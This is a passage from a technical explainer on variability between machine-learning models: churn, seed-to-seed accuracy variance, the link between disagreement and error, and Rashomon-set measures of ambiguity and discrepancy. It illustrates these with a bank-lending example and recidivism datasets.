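Models can also differ in confidence even when churn is low. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained 100 small image classifiers and found two that had similar accuracy and similar churn relative to the average of the other models, but one was unsure about many more images. If two loan models differed in this way, a bank that sends uncertain cases to a loan officer would send more with one model than with the other. The paper's test compares the overall distribution of scores, not the scores case by case, so it could miss a difference between two models that swap the scores of two applicants.

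The bank should report both churn, which shows how many decisions would change, and the mean absolute difference, which shows how far the scores moved. If one model tends to give more extreme scores than the other, the bank should first check both models' scores against actual outcomes, because part of the difference may only reflect overconfidence.

### How much churn to expect

The ImageNet figures date from 2021, and later studies have measured churn on other tasks. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports churn for three independent runs on several image datasets. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) recommends measures that take error rates into account, because accurate models can't disagree much. One such measure shows where churn lies between its minimum and maximum possible values. For equally accurate models, this measure equals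 churn divided by the sum of the error rates, as in the last column below.

| Task | Source | Accuracy | Churn | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 76.0% | 15.2% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | *Exponential Moving Average* | 95.3% | 3.8% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (best model) | *Exponential Moving Average* | 81.1% | 15.7% | 41% |
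| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | *Exponential Moving Average* | 66.0% | 29.4% | 43% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | Zhou and colleagues | 85.1% | 5.2% | 17% |
| WiC, word meanings | Zhou and colleagues | 68.4% | 20.9% | 33% |
| COPA, causes and effects | Zhou and colleagues | 73.2% | 32.4% | 60% |
| Drugs entering the brain | Prastalo and Jablonka | 86.7% | 8.0% | 30% |
| Heat stability of porous materials | Prastalo and Jablonka | 71.8% | 21.8% | 39% |

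Churn varies by a factor of more than eight across these tasks, but churn as a share of its maximum varies by a factor of only about three and a half. Much of the variation in churn therefore comes from some tasks being harder than others. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the chemistry models also had different training data and accuracy on COPA varied considerably from seed to seed.

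The closest evidence for a bank comes from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024), which compared neural networks trained on part of a dataset with networks trained on all of it. On a large mortgage dataset, churn was 0.7% when the first model was trained on 95% of the data and 4.2% when it was trained on half. On a credit dataset, the figures were 2.9% and 5.0%. With a network designed to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, churn on the mortgage data was 12%, rather than 4.2%, when the first model was trained on half the data.

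### Common mistakes

*ComponentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computer interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks, with no retraining in between. It passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, but the result changed on 17.3% of them. Anyone comparing two versions of such an agent should first measure how often the old version's results change between runs, or they may blame the update for ordinary variation.

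**Comparing models at different thresholds.** Changing the approval threshold causes churn even if the model stays the same. If the bank raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, churn is the share of applicants who score between the two. Similarly, if one model approves 60% of applicants and another approves 70%, they must disagree on at least 10%, however similarly they rank people. To separate the effect of the thresholds from differences in ranking, the bank can set the thresholds so that both models approve the same share, then measure churn again. It should still report churn at the thresholds it will use, since those determine who gets a loan.

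Overall churn doesn't show which classes the changes fall on. Suppose two models each refuse 50 of 1,000 applicants and disagree on 50. Churn is only 5%, but the models agree on only 25 refusals, so switching from one to the other would reverse half of the first model's refusals. Cohen's kappa reflects this by comparing churn with the disagreement expected if the models refused applicants independently, which is 9.5% here. Kappa is 1 − 5 ÷ 9.5, or 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

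Overall churn doesn't show which groups the changes fall on. Churn of 4% across 10,000 applicants could mean 2% among 9,000 of them and 22% among the other 1,000. The bank should calculate churn separately for each group. It should also count approvals that became refusals separately from refusals that became approvals, because two groups can have the same churn even if one mostly gains loans and the other mostly loses them.

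## Reading differences in accuracy between training runs

Suppose the bank trains ten versions of its credit model with different seeds and tests them all on the same 10,000 past applicants. The highest score is 90.4% and the lowest is 89.7%. The highest-scoring version may be a better model, which would make fewer mistakes on future applicants, or it may have scored higher on these applicants by chance. A model's true accuracy is the share of predictions it would get right on an unlimited supply of cases from the same source as the test set.

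### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data), varying only the seed. After 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. For most of the benchmark's history, the two leading methods were less than one point apart.

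Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half to see whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. After only 4 passes through the training data, however, scores on the two halves were strongly correlated, so networks that have not finished training do differ in quality.

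Picard reported in 2021 that 50 ImageNet runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 points in accuracy and a gap of 0.5 points between best and worst. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) recounts that Picard found this worrying because researchers usually treat half a point on ImageNet as significant. But the best and worst of 50 random draws are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so this gap does not show that any seed was better.

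### Separating luck from quality

Jordan also checked whether errors on different images were independent. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the 64-pass runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

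If errors are independent, a run's score is like the total from 10,000 coin tosses, each with its own bias. The variance that luck gives to accuracy is then:

variance from luck = (1/*n*²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of test cases and eᵢ is the share of runs that get case *i* wrong. Any variance beyond the value this formula gives means errors on different cases tend to occur in the same runs, so some runs really are better than others. Jordan proved that this excess, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy.

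For the 64-pass runs, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy. The table compares this with Jordan's other experiments. BERT-base and BERT-large are two sizes of an early language model. Jordan fine-tuned each one 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

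| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) | Share of variance that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The last column also shows roughly how much of a run's lead over the average run would carry over to new cases. A fully trained CIFAR-10 run that scores half a point above average is probably about 0.025 points better than average on new cases. A BERT-large run that scores three points above average is probably about 2.6 points better.

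### Why equally good runs get different scores

The size of the part due to luck follows from class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues defined. A training procedure has this property if, among the cases that a share *q* of its runs give a certain label, a share *q* have that label. For example, 30% of the images that 30% of runs call a cat should be cats. The property applies to the whole pool of runs, and a single run can be badly overconfident even if the pool is calibrated.

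If there are two labels and the procedure is calibrated, then among all the cases that a share *q* of runs label positive, a share *q* are truly positive.

- **Error.** A run is wrong if it predicts positive for a negative case, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*), or negative for a positive case, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. The expected error is 2*q*(1 − *q*).
- **Disagreement.** Two runs disagree if one predicts positive and the other negative. This can happen in two ways, so the probability is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).
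- **Variance.** On any one case, a run is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, depending on the true label. Either way, the variance of the result is *q*(1 − *q*), half the expected error.

Averaging over all values of *q* gives two results. The expected disagreement between two runs equals the expected error of one run, as Jiang and colleagues proved. And if errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy is about error/2*n*, as Jordan proved. (Jordan's full formula adds the variance in true accuracy, which is tiny for ordinary training.)

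For the bank, with 10% error and 10,000 test cases, the variance is 0.10 ÷ 20,000, or 0.000005. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.22 percentage points. Among ten equally good versions, the highest and lowest test accuracies will typically be about 0.7 points apart, which is the gap the bank saw.

The test of wins and losses from the previous section would have misled the bank here. With 10% churn, the two versions disagree on 1,000 applicants, and a 0.7-point gap means 535 wins and 465 losses, which passes the test's threshold of 527 wins. But the test is valid only if the bank chose the two versions before seeing their scores, which isn't the case when it compares the best of ten with the worst.

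Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-label tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into positive and negative groups in every possible way. The predicted and observed standard deviations matched closely (R² = 0.996). The textbook formula, error × (1 − error)/*n*, did much worse because it treats every case as equally likely to be misclassified, when most cases are classified correctly in nearly every run and add almost no variance.

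With more than two labels, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least error/(*n* × number of labels). For the ten-class CIFAR-10 runs, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.07 points. The two-label formula would give 0.17, much closer to the observed 0.149.

### Equal quality, different mistakes

Jordan's results show that the choice of seed has little effect on how many cases a model gets wrong, but it can change which ones. If the bank's versions are calibrated and have 10% error, any two of them disagree on about 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, but the number of correct decisions they make typically differs by only about 30.

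Variation between training runs can harm individuals even when it is harmless on average. An applicant whose case was like Jordan's second image would get the right decision from 60.7% of versions of the model and the wrong one from the rest.

Changing the seed barely affected the linear model that Jordan trained on CIFAR-10, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points across runs. Such a model isn't calibrated in Jiang and colleagues' sense, because all the runs agree even on the cases they get wrong.

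### When one run really is better

Fine-tuning is sometimes unstable, so some runs fail while others succeed. Jordan's main example is BERT-large, whose test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs. Dodge and colleagues had recommended in 2020 fine-tuning BERT many times and keeping the best run. Jordan's results support this for BERT-large but not for BERT-base. The BERT-base runs in the top 15% on the validation set (data held out for choosing between models) scored only 0.09 points above the average on the test set.

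Newer language models can be unstable too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. If the scores differed only by chance, their standard deviation would be roughly one point. The run that scored 68.7 did much worse on logic and failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. In one of their models, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. A shift like that changes many answers at once, so the errors are no longer independent.

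Noisy training data can also make accuracy differ between runs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on data with 40% of the labels flipped. With one seed the model did as well as before, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed.

Evidence on how much language models trained from scratch vary between seeds is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent training with a few outliers. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds on many benchmarks, but the comparison didn't separate luck on the test questions from real differences in quality.

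A higher learning rate can also increase the differences in true accuracy between runs. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small language model. Once the noise caused by limited test data was subtracted, differences between seeds were up to three times larger at high learning rates or small batch sizes.

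Jordan's other main exception is test data unlike the training data. Among 1,000 ImageNet runs, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of objects. Accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, another set of unusual images, so a run that was good on sketches was not generally better. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) found larger typical spreads between seeds, 2.3 and 1.2 points on two image datasets from new settings, but those figures include chance variation from the particular test images used.

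Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in other qualities. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured the share of inputs for which a proof could guarantee that small changes would not alter the prediction. Across only ten seeds, this share varied by up to 83 percentage points. Seeds that had a high share on one set of test data tended to have a high share on a second set. The correlation was 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another, compared with 3.1% for accuracy in Jordan's work.

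### Where disagreement stops matching error

If the disagreement rate between two training runs equals their error rate, the bank can estimate that error rate without waiting years to learn who repays. It can train two versions of its model, run both on new applicants and count the disagreements. Jiang and colleagues proposed this use of their result. But the estimate depends on calibration, and real runs are often not calibrated well enough for it to be accurate.

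Two models trained on the same data usually disagree on fewer cases than either gets wrong. The gap was modest for Jiang and colleagues' image classifiers. In one experiment, pairs that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of test images, while each network got 33.7% wrong. The gap was much larger for some of the fine-tuned language models in the previous section. On BoolQ, using the disagreement rate to estimate the error rate would have made an 85% accurate model look 95% accurate.

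This happens when the pool is overconfident. Suppose 90% of versions approve each applicant in a group, but only 80% of the group will repay. On average, two versions disagree on 18% of these applicants, because 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. But each version misclassifies 26% of them on average, approving 18% who will default and refusing 8% who would repay. In general, if a share *p* of the group is positive and a share *q* of versions predict positive for each member, error minus disagreement is (*p* − *q*)(1 − 2*q*), which is zero when *p* equals *q*.

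Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, pointed out that the method is circular, because the bank can't check whether the runs are calibrated on new data without the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. Error rose almost in step with disagreement, so disagreement can still help identify risky cases even when it gives the wrong error rate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resembles the training data.

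Later work found that even this assumption can fail. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, sorted CIFAR-10 images into five groups by how blue they were and ran the experiment separately on each group. In one group, networks were wrong on 41% of images but disagreed on only 31%. The gap between error and disagreement ranged from 5 to 10 points across the five groups. Merging the original classes into broader ones left the gap at 4 or 5 points, about the same as with the original classes. Jiang, Baek and Kolter had predicted this from a simple model in which networks reliably learn common visual features but vary in which rare ones they learn. In that model, disagreement tracks error only if common and rare features keep the right proportions.

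Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can agree so much on unfamiliar data that their disagreement understates their error. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared several ways of making fine-tuned copies differ, and found that disagreement tracked accuracy best when the final layer started from new random weights. Some other sources of randomness produced too little disagreement. If a bank fine-tunes a language model, low disagreement between copies is therefore not proof of low error.

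### Choosing among finished runs

The bank can check whether its own versions differ in quality without training thousands of them. With two labels, a case that a share *q* of runs label positive contributes 2*q*(1 − *q*) to churn, and the variance in whether it is labelled correctly is *q*(1 − *q*), even if the runs are not calibrated. If errors are independent across cases, the standard deviation of accuracy is therefore √(churn / (2*n*)), where churn is the average over all pairs of versions and *n* is the number of test cases. With 8% churn and 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points.

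The bank can compare this predicted standard deviation with the one it observes. If the ten versions are equally good, the observed value will be more than about 1.4 times the predicted one only 5% of the time. If the ratio is below 1.4, the bank has no good evidence that the top scorer is better. If it is higher, the bank should pick the best version on one set of labelled cases and measure its accuracy on another. With ten runs, the bank can detect a failure like those of BERT-large, but not differences as small as Jordan's 0.033 points.

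Even when picking the best seed helps, other choices may help more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, using 100 seeds for each design. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss reduced test loss by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical seed. Switching from a simple linear design to the best one reduced it by 0.039, about 13 times as much.

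If researchers compare two training methods using one run of each, the difference in scores may come only from the random seeds. In the image generators that Dufour and colleagues studied, the largest model with its best seed needed 1 million training steps to match the score it reached after 2 million with its worst seed. Researchers comparing single runs could mistake a gap like that for evidence that one method trains twice as fast.

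To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference *d* in accuracy between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about 21 × (*s*/*d*)² runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. With the 4.4-point standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, detecting a 6.3-point difference takes about 11 runs per method, and a 3.2-point difference takes about 40. The bank's standard deviation is 0.22 points, so it could detect a 0.4-point difference with about seven runs per method. More runs average out the variation from random seeds, but the test set may still happen to suit one method better, and only more test cases can reduce that risk.

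## Measuring disagreement across all near-best models

If the bank retrains its model ten times, it learns how those ten versions differ, but not how many applicants would get a different answer from some equally good model that none of the runs produced. To find that out, it needs measures that cover the whole set of near-best models.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model h₀, which has the lowest training error of all models of the chosen kind. If R(h) is the error of model h and ε is the tolerance, the Rashomon set contains every model of that kind for which:

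R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

They then define two measures over the *n* cases in the data:

ambiguity = (1/*n*) × Σ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/*n*) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Both maximums run over the models in the Rashomon set. For ambiguity, the maximum is inside the sum, so the bank can pick a different near-best model for each applicant, choosing one that reverses that applicant's result if any does. For discrepancy, the bank has to use the same model for all applicants, so discrepancy never exceeds ambiguity.

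In the hundred-point example, with classifier A as the baseline and a tolerance of zero, B, C and D each change the predictions for 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Together they change the prediction for every point, so ambiguity is 100%.

Some papers define ambiguity without a baseline. *Data as a Lever* (2025) counts a case as ambiguous if any two models in the set disagree on it. If the baseline belongs to the set, this gives the same result as comparing each model with the baseline, because when two models give different labels, at least one of them differs from the baseline.

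Discrepancy has an upper limit that depends on the baseline's error. As with any pair of models, the churn between h and h₀ can't exceed the sum of their error rates, R(h₀) + R(h). Since R(h) is at most R(h₀) + ε:

discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε

If the bank's baseline has 10% error and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, no near-best model can change more than 21% of decisions. In the hundred-point example, the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which equals the actual discrepancy.

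The same example shows that ambiguity can be far higher than this limit, because each model can change the predictions for different cases. A weak baseline allows more conflicting predictions, so Marx and colleagues recommend measuring against the best baseline available.

### Computing both measures exactly

A linear classifier can have infinitely many sets of weights, so the bank can't check them one by one. Marx and colleagues instead turn each measure into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver splits the possibilities into branches, calculates the best result each branch could contain, and discards any that can't beat the best solution found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no better solution exists.

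For discrepancy, the program looks for the near-best classifier that agrees with the baseline on as few cases as possible:

1. The unknowns are the classifier's weights and a switch aᵢ for each case. The switch is 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline on that case and 0 if it disagrees.
2. The constraint Mᵢaᵢ ≥ γ + h₀(xᵢ) × s(xᵢ) ties the switches to the weights. Here the labels are +1 and −1, s(xᵢ) is the new classifier's score, γ is a tiny margin such as 0.0001, and Mᵢ is a number large enough that the constraint always holds when the switch is 1. If the two classifiers agree, the right-hand side is positive and the switch has to be 1. If they clearly disagree, it can be 0.
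3. Another constraint keeps the new classifier within the tolerance. A disagreement adds an error if the baseline was right and removes one if the baseline was wrong. The errors added minus the errors removed, divided by *n*, can't exceed ε.
4. The solver makes the sum of the switches as small as possible. The share of switches left at 0 is the discrepancy.

Computing ambiguity requires solving one optimization problem per case. The solver searches for the most accurate linear classifier that gives case *i* the opposite label from the baseline. If that classifier's error is within ε of the baseline's, the case is ambiguous. In the hundred-point example, the best classifier that reverses A's label for (0, 0) is D. It has the same 25% error as A, so the 25 points at (0, 0) are ambiguous even when ε is zero.

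The difference between the two errors is also the smallest tolerance at which the case becomes ambiguous. One pass through the data therefore gives ambiguity for every tolerance. (The published pseudocode leaves ε out of this comparison, apparently by mistake, but the formula in the text includes it.)

The method is slow. Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours to compute each measure on each dataset. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a range that must contain the true value.

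### The recidivism results

Marx and colleagues applied these programs to eight datasets on whether defendants or released prisoners in the United States were rearrested or failed to appear in court. Two of the datasets came from records that the news organisation ProPublica published about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The best linear classifiers had training errors between 31% and 38%. At a tolerance of 1 percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

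On the COMPAS data for rearrest on any charge, the baseline was wrong on 32.7% of training cases. At the same tolerance, discrepancy was about 17% and ambiguity was 44%. One alternative classifier with 33.6% error changed 16.8% of the training predictions and 15.1% of the test predictions. Its error was only 0.9 points higher, so it must have made new mistakes on about 8.9% of cases and corrected the baseline on about 7.9%. For one defendant whom the baseline predicted would be rearrested, the solver found a classifier with the same training and test error that predicted the opposite and changed almost no one else's prediction.

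On the COMPAS data for violent crime, ambiguity was higher among African-American defendants (72.9%) than among white defendants (37.2%). Adding fairness as a tie-breaker didn't settle which model to use. On the data for any rearrest, 102 of the near-best models had a difference in accuracy between African-American defendants and others that was within 1% of the smallest.

An ambiguity of 44% means that, for 44% of cases, at least one near-best classifier would reverse the prediction, however unlikely ordinary training is to find that classifier. The figure is relevant to a defendant who wants to know whether any equally defensible model would have helped, but it greatly overstates how often retraining would change a prediction.

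### When the model gives a risk score

Two models can give everyone the same label and still disagree about a person's risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two classifiers that agree on every label in a synthetic dataset and have almost the same loss, 0.41 and 0.42. One puts the risk for a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would offer such an applicant very different rates depending on which model it used.

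They define the viable prediction range as the interval from the lowest to the highest score that any near-best model gives a person:

V(x) = [min_h h(x), max_h h(x)]

Ambiguity then becomes the share of people whose score differs from the baseline score by at least a chosen amount δ under at least one near-best model. Discrepancy becomes the largest share of people whose scores change by at least δ when a single near-best model replaces the baseline.

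To find the range for one applicant, the bank would choose target scores, such as 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.99. For each target, it would retrain a logistic regression so that the applicant's score reaches or passes the target, then check whether the loss is still within the tolerance. The lowest and highest scores among the models within the tolerance give the range. Because the targets are spaced apart, the true range may be slightly wider.

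The table gives results for three of their seven datasets, with a tolerance of 1% and a δ of 20 percentage points.

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |

In the apnoea data, almost every patient's score could change by 20 points under some near-best model, but no single near-best model would change more than 1.2% of patients' scores by that much. A hospital should report both the first measure, ambiguity, and the second, discrepancy, because discrepancy alone would make its scores look very stable and ambiguity alone would make them look nearly worthless.

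Ambiguity was most common among unusual people. Across the datasets, fewer than 10% of cases with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous, probably because a model that changes the prediction for one of them must change it for all the copies, which reduces accuracy more. For rearrest, ambiguity was 98% among Hispanic people, 49% among white people and 39% among African Americans. This ordering differs from what Marx and colleagues found for violent crime, so the bank can't assume that the same group will be most affected under every measure.

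### Finding the near-best models

Exact integer programs work only for simple models, so researchers have developed other ways to explore the Rashomon set.

A computer can list every near-best model when the models are small decision trees, which classify a case through a short series of yes-or-no questions. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that avoids checking them all by ruling out many at once. It scores a tree by its error plus a small penalty for each leaf, an endpoint that determines the classification, so lower scores are better. Suppose the best tree scores 0.30 and the cutoff for near-best trees is 0.33. If the finished leaves of a partly built tree already misclassify 31% of cases,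 and its three leaves add 0.01 each, its score will be at least 0.34 even if the rest of the tree makes no errors. The algorithm can therefore discard every tree that would complete it.

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, this method found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method for sampling trees found 488 distinct trees, and three methods that trained trees on many subsets of the data each found about 20,000. Most of those trees weren't near-best. Some sets of near-best trees are too large to store (one setting for COMPAS gave 10¹² trees), but the algorithm can draw trees from them at random. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduces a newer method that produces trees in order from best to worst, so a user can stop after any number.

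A directed search looks for conflicting models without listing every near-best model. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, replace the number of cases on which two classifiers agree, which is hard to optimise, with a smoother measure. For each case that both classifiers put on the same side, their method multiplies the case's distances from the two decision boundaries. It then trains a new classifier while capping the average of these products, and a lower cap forces more disagreement. The method is up to 10,000 times faster than the exact programs and handles some curved boundaries, but it doesn't guarantee finding the model that disagrees most.

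For neural networks, *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) starts with one trained network, randomly removes or rescales some of its weights, and keeps the altered versions whose loss stays within the tolerance. This is 20 to 5,000 times faster than baselines such as retraining. But because all the versions come from the same network, they may miss near-best models that solve the problem very differently. The paper also describes a slower search that adjusts a trained network's weights to push one person's score towards each possible class until the loss reaches the tolerance.

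*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) reports that retraining remains the most common method. Researchers train models from different random starting weights, reject those outside the tolerance and continue until they have enough. Apicella and colleagues call the result an "empirical Rashomon set" because it contains only models that the training procedure can produce.

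| Method | Models it works for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | Linear classifiers | Nothing, if the solver finishes |
| Full enumeration | Small decision trees and some sets of rules | Nothing |
| Faster directed search | Linear and some nonlinear classifiers | The most conflicting models |
| Random draws from an enumerated set | Small decision trees | Rare conflicts |
| Dropout | Neural networks | Models far from the starting network |
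| Retraining | Any | Models that training rarely or never produces |

A method that finds only some of the near-best models will understate ambiguity and discrepancy, because both are maximums, and the maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over the whole set. The exception is when the best model found is worse than the true best, because a cutoff based on it may let in models that aren't near-best.

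### Why variety matters more than numbers

The size of the understatement varies greatly. Marx and colleagues also estimated disagreement on COMPAS without their exact programs, by training 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights. These models gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with true values of 44% and 17%.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) found most of the disagreement using a tiny fraction of the near-best models. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 retrained decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48%. Full enumeration found more than two million near-best trees, with an ambiguity of 52%.

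The main reason is probably that Marx and colleagues varied only the penalties, while Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the training data, settings and seeds. Logistic regressions trained on the same data tend to have similar decision boundaries, but small changes in the data can produce a very different tree.

A direct test of the effect of new data used synthetic cases, half of which had labels as random as coin tosses. Near-best models should split evenly on those cases and agree on the rest. In a pool of 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 cases, the trees disagreed far too little, even though they had different settings and seeds. Estimates from only 200 trees, each trained on its own bootstrap resample, came close to the true level of disagreement. But each resample had just 800 cases, and smaller training sets make trees vary more, so full-sized resamples might show less disagreement.

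A bank that has to rely on retraining should therefore resample its data and vary its settings before it trains with more random seeds. Even then, it can use the pool of retrained models to prove that near-best models disagree about an applicant, but not to prove that they all agree.

### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should reflect how precisely the bank can tell good models apart. Marx and colleagues recommend making it large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use. The bank can estimate its uncertainty about the models' performance with the bootstrap or cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). It could also use a generalisation bound, which limits how far error on new cases is likely to exceed training error, but these bounds are often very loose.

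Two equally good versions of the bank's model typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points in measured accuracy on 10,000 test cases. A difference smaller than about 0.6 points could easily be chance, so the bank has no good reason to rule out a model that scores 0.5 points below its baseline.

The bank needs a larger tolerance if it measures from the top scorer in a pool, because that model's score is probably inflated by luck. In a synthetic experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues, half the labels were coin tosses, so no model could have a true accuracy above about 75%, but the best tree scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test cases. A 1-point tolerance would have set the cutoff at 77.2% and excluded nearly all the equally good trees. The researchers used a tolerance of 10 points, which avoids that problem but admits trees that score only 68.2%. The bank could instead measure from the average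 score of its best configuration.

Studies also define "tolerance" differently. Marx and colleagues use an absolute tolerance, so 1% allows error to rise from 32.7% to 33.7%. Xin and colleagues use a relative tolerance, so 1% allows a score of 0.327 to rise by only about 0.003.

The choice of performance measure also affects how much disagreement is found. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that ambiguity and discrepancy changed considerably when they defined near-best models by how well the scores ranked people instead of by loss. A bank that uses its model to rank applicants should therefore choose near-best models by how well they rank. Like Heilmann and colleagues, it can also require several things at once, such as good accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Adding a requirement may shrink the set of near-best models but cannot enlarge it.

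Finally, the bank has to decide which data to use for measuring error and conflict. Marx and colleagues used the training data for both, which is reasonable for simple linear models whose training and test errors are close. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so the bank should measure the network's error on held-out cases.

Any single tolerance can be disputed, so the bank should calculate ambiguity and discrepancy at several tolerances and publish all the results. If ambiguity is 5% at a tolerance of 0.5 points and 40% at 1 point, readers should know that the conclusion depends on the tolerance chosen.

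### What happens as the pool grows

Adding models to the bank's pool can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because an applicant counts toward it if even one near-best model reverses their result.

Average agreement is the probability that two models drawn at random from the pool give the same prediction for a random case. It can rise or fall as models are added to the pool. Suppose one model approves an applicant and another refuses. The only pair disagrees, so agreement for this applicant is 0%. If the bank adds eight more models and they all approve, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree and agreement rises to 80%, although the applicant still counts as ambiguous.

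Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a measure between the two, δ-ambiguity, which is the share of cases on which more than a fraction δ of the models give the minority prediction. With δ at zero, this is ordinary ambiguity. With δ at 0.4, a case counts only if the models are close to evenly split, so a single unusual model in a large pool has no effect. δ-ambiguity can also fall as the pool grows. Compared with full enumeration, retraining overestimated it on two datasets and underestimated it on a third.

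Both average agreement and δ-ambiguity depend on how often each kind of model appears in the pool. Enumeration counts every near-best tree once, including trees that ordinary training would almost never produce, while retraining gives more weight to the trees that training tends to find. The retrained pool is therefore the better guide to what a rerun would have decided, even though it is incomplete.

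### The lowest possible average agreement

Accurate models can't disagree too often, whether in a pair or a larger pool. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the lowest possible average agreement among *K* models with average error *L* on a two-label problem.

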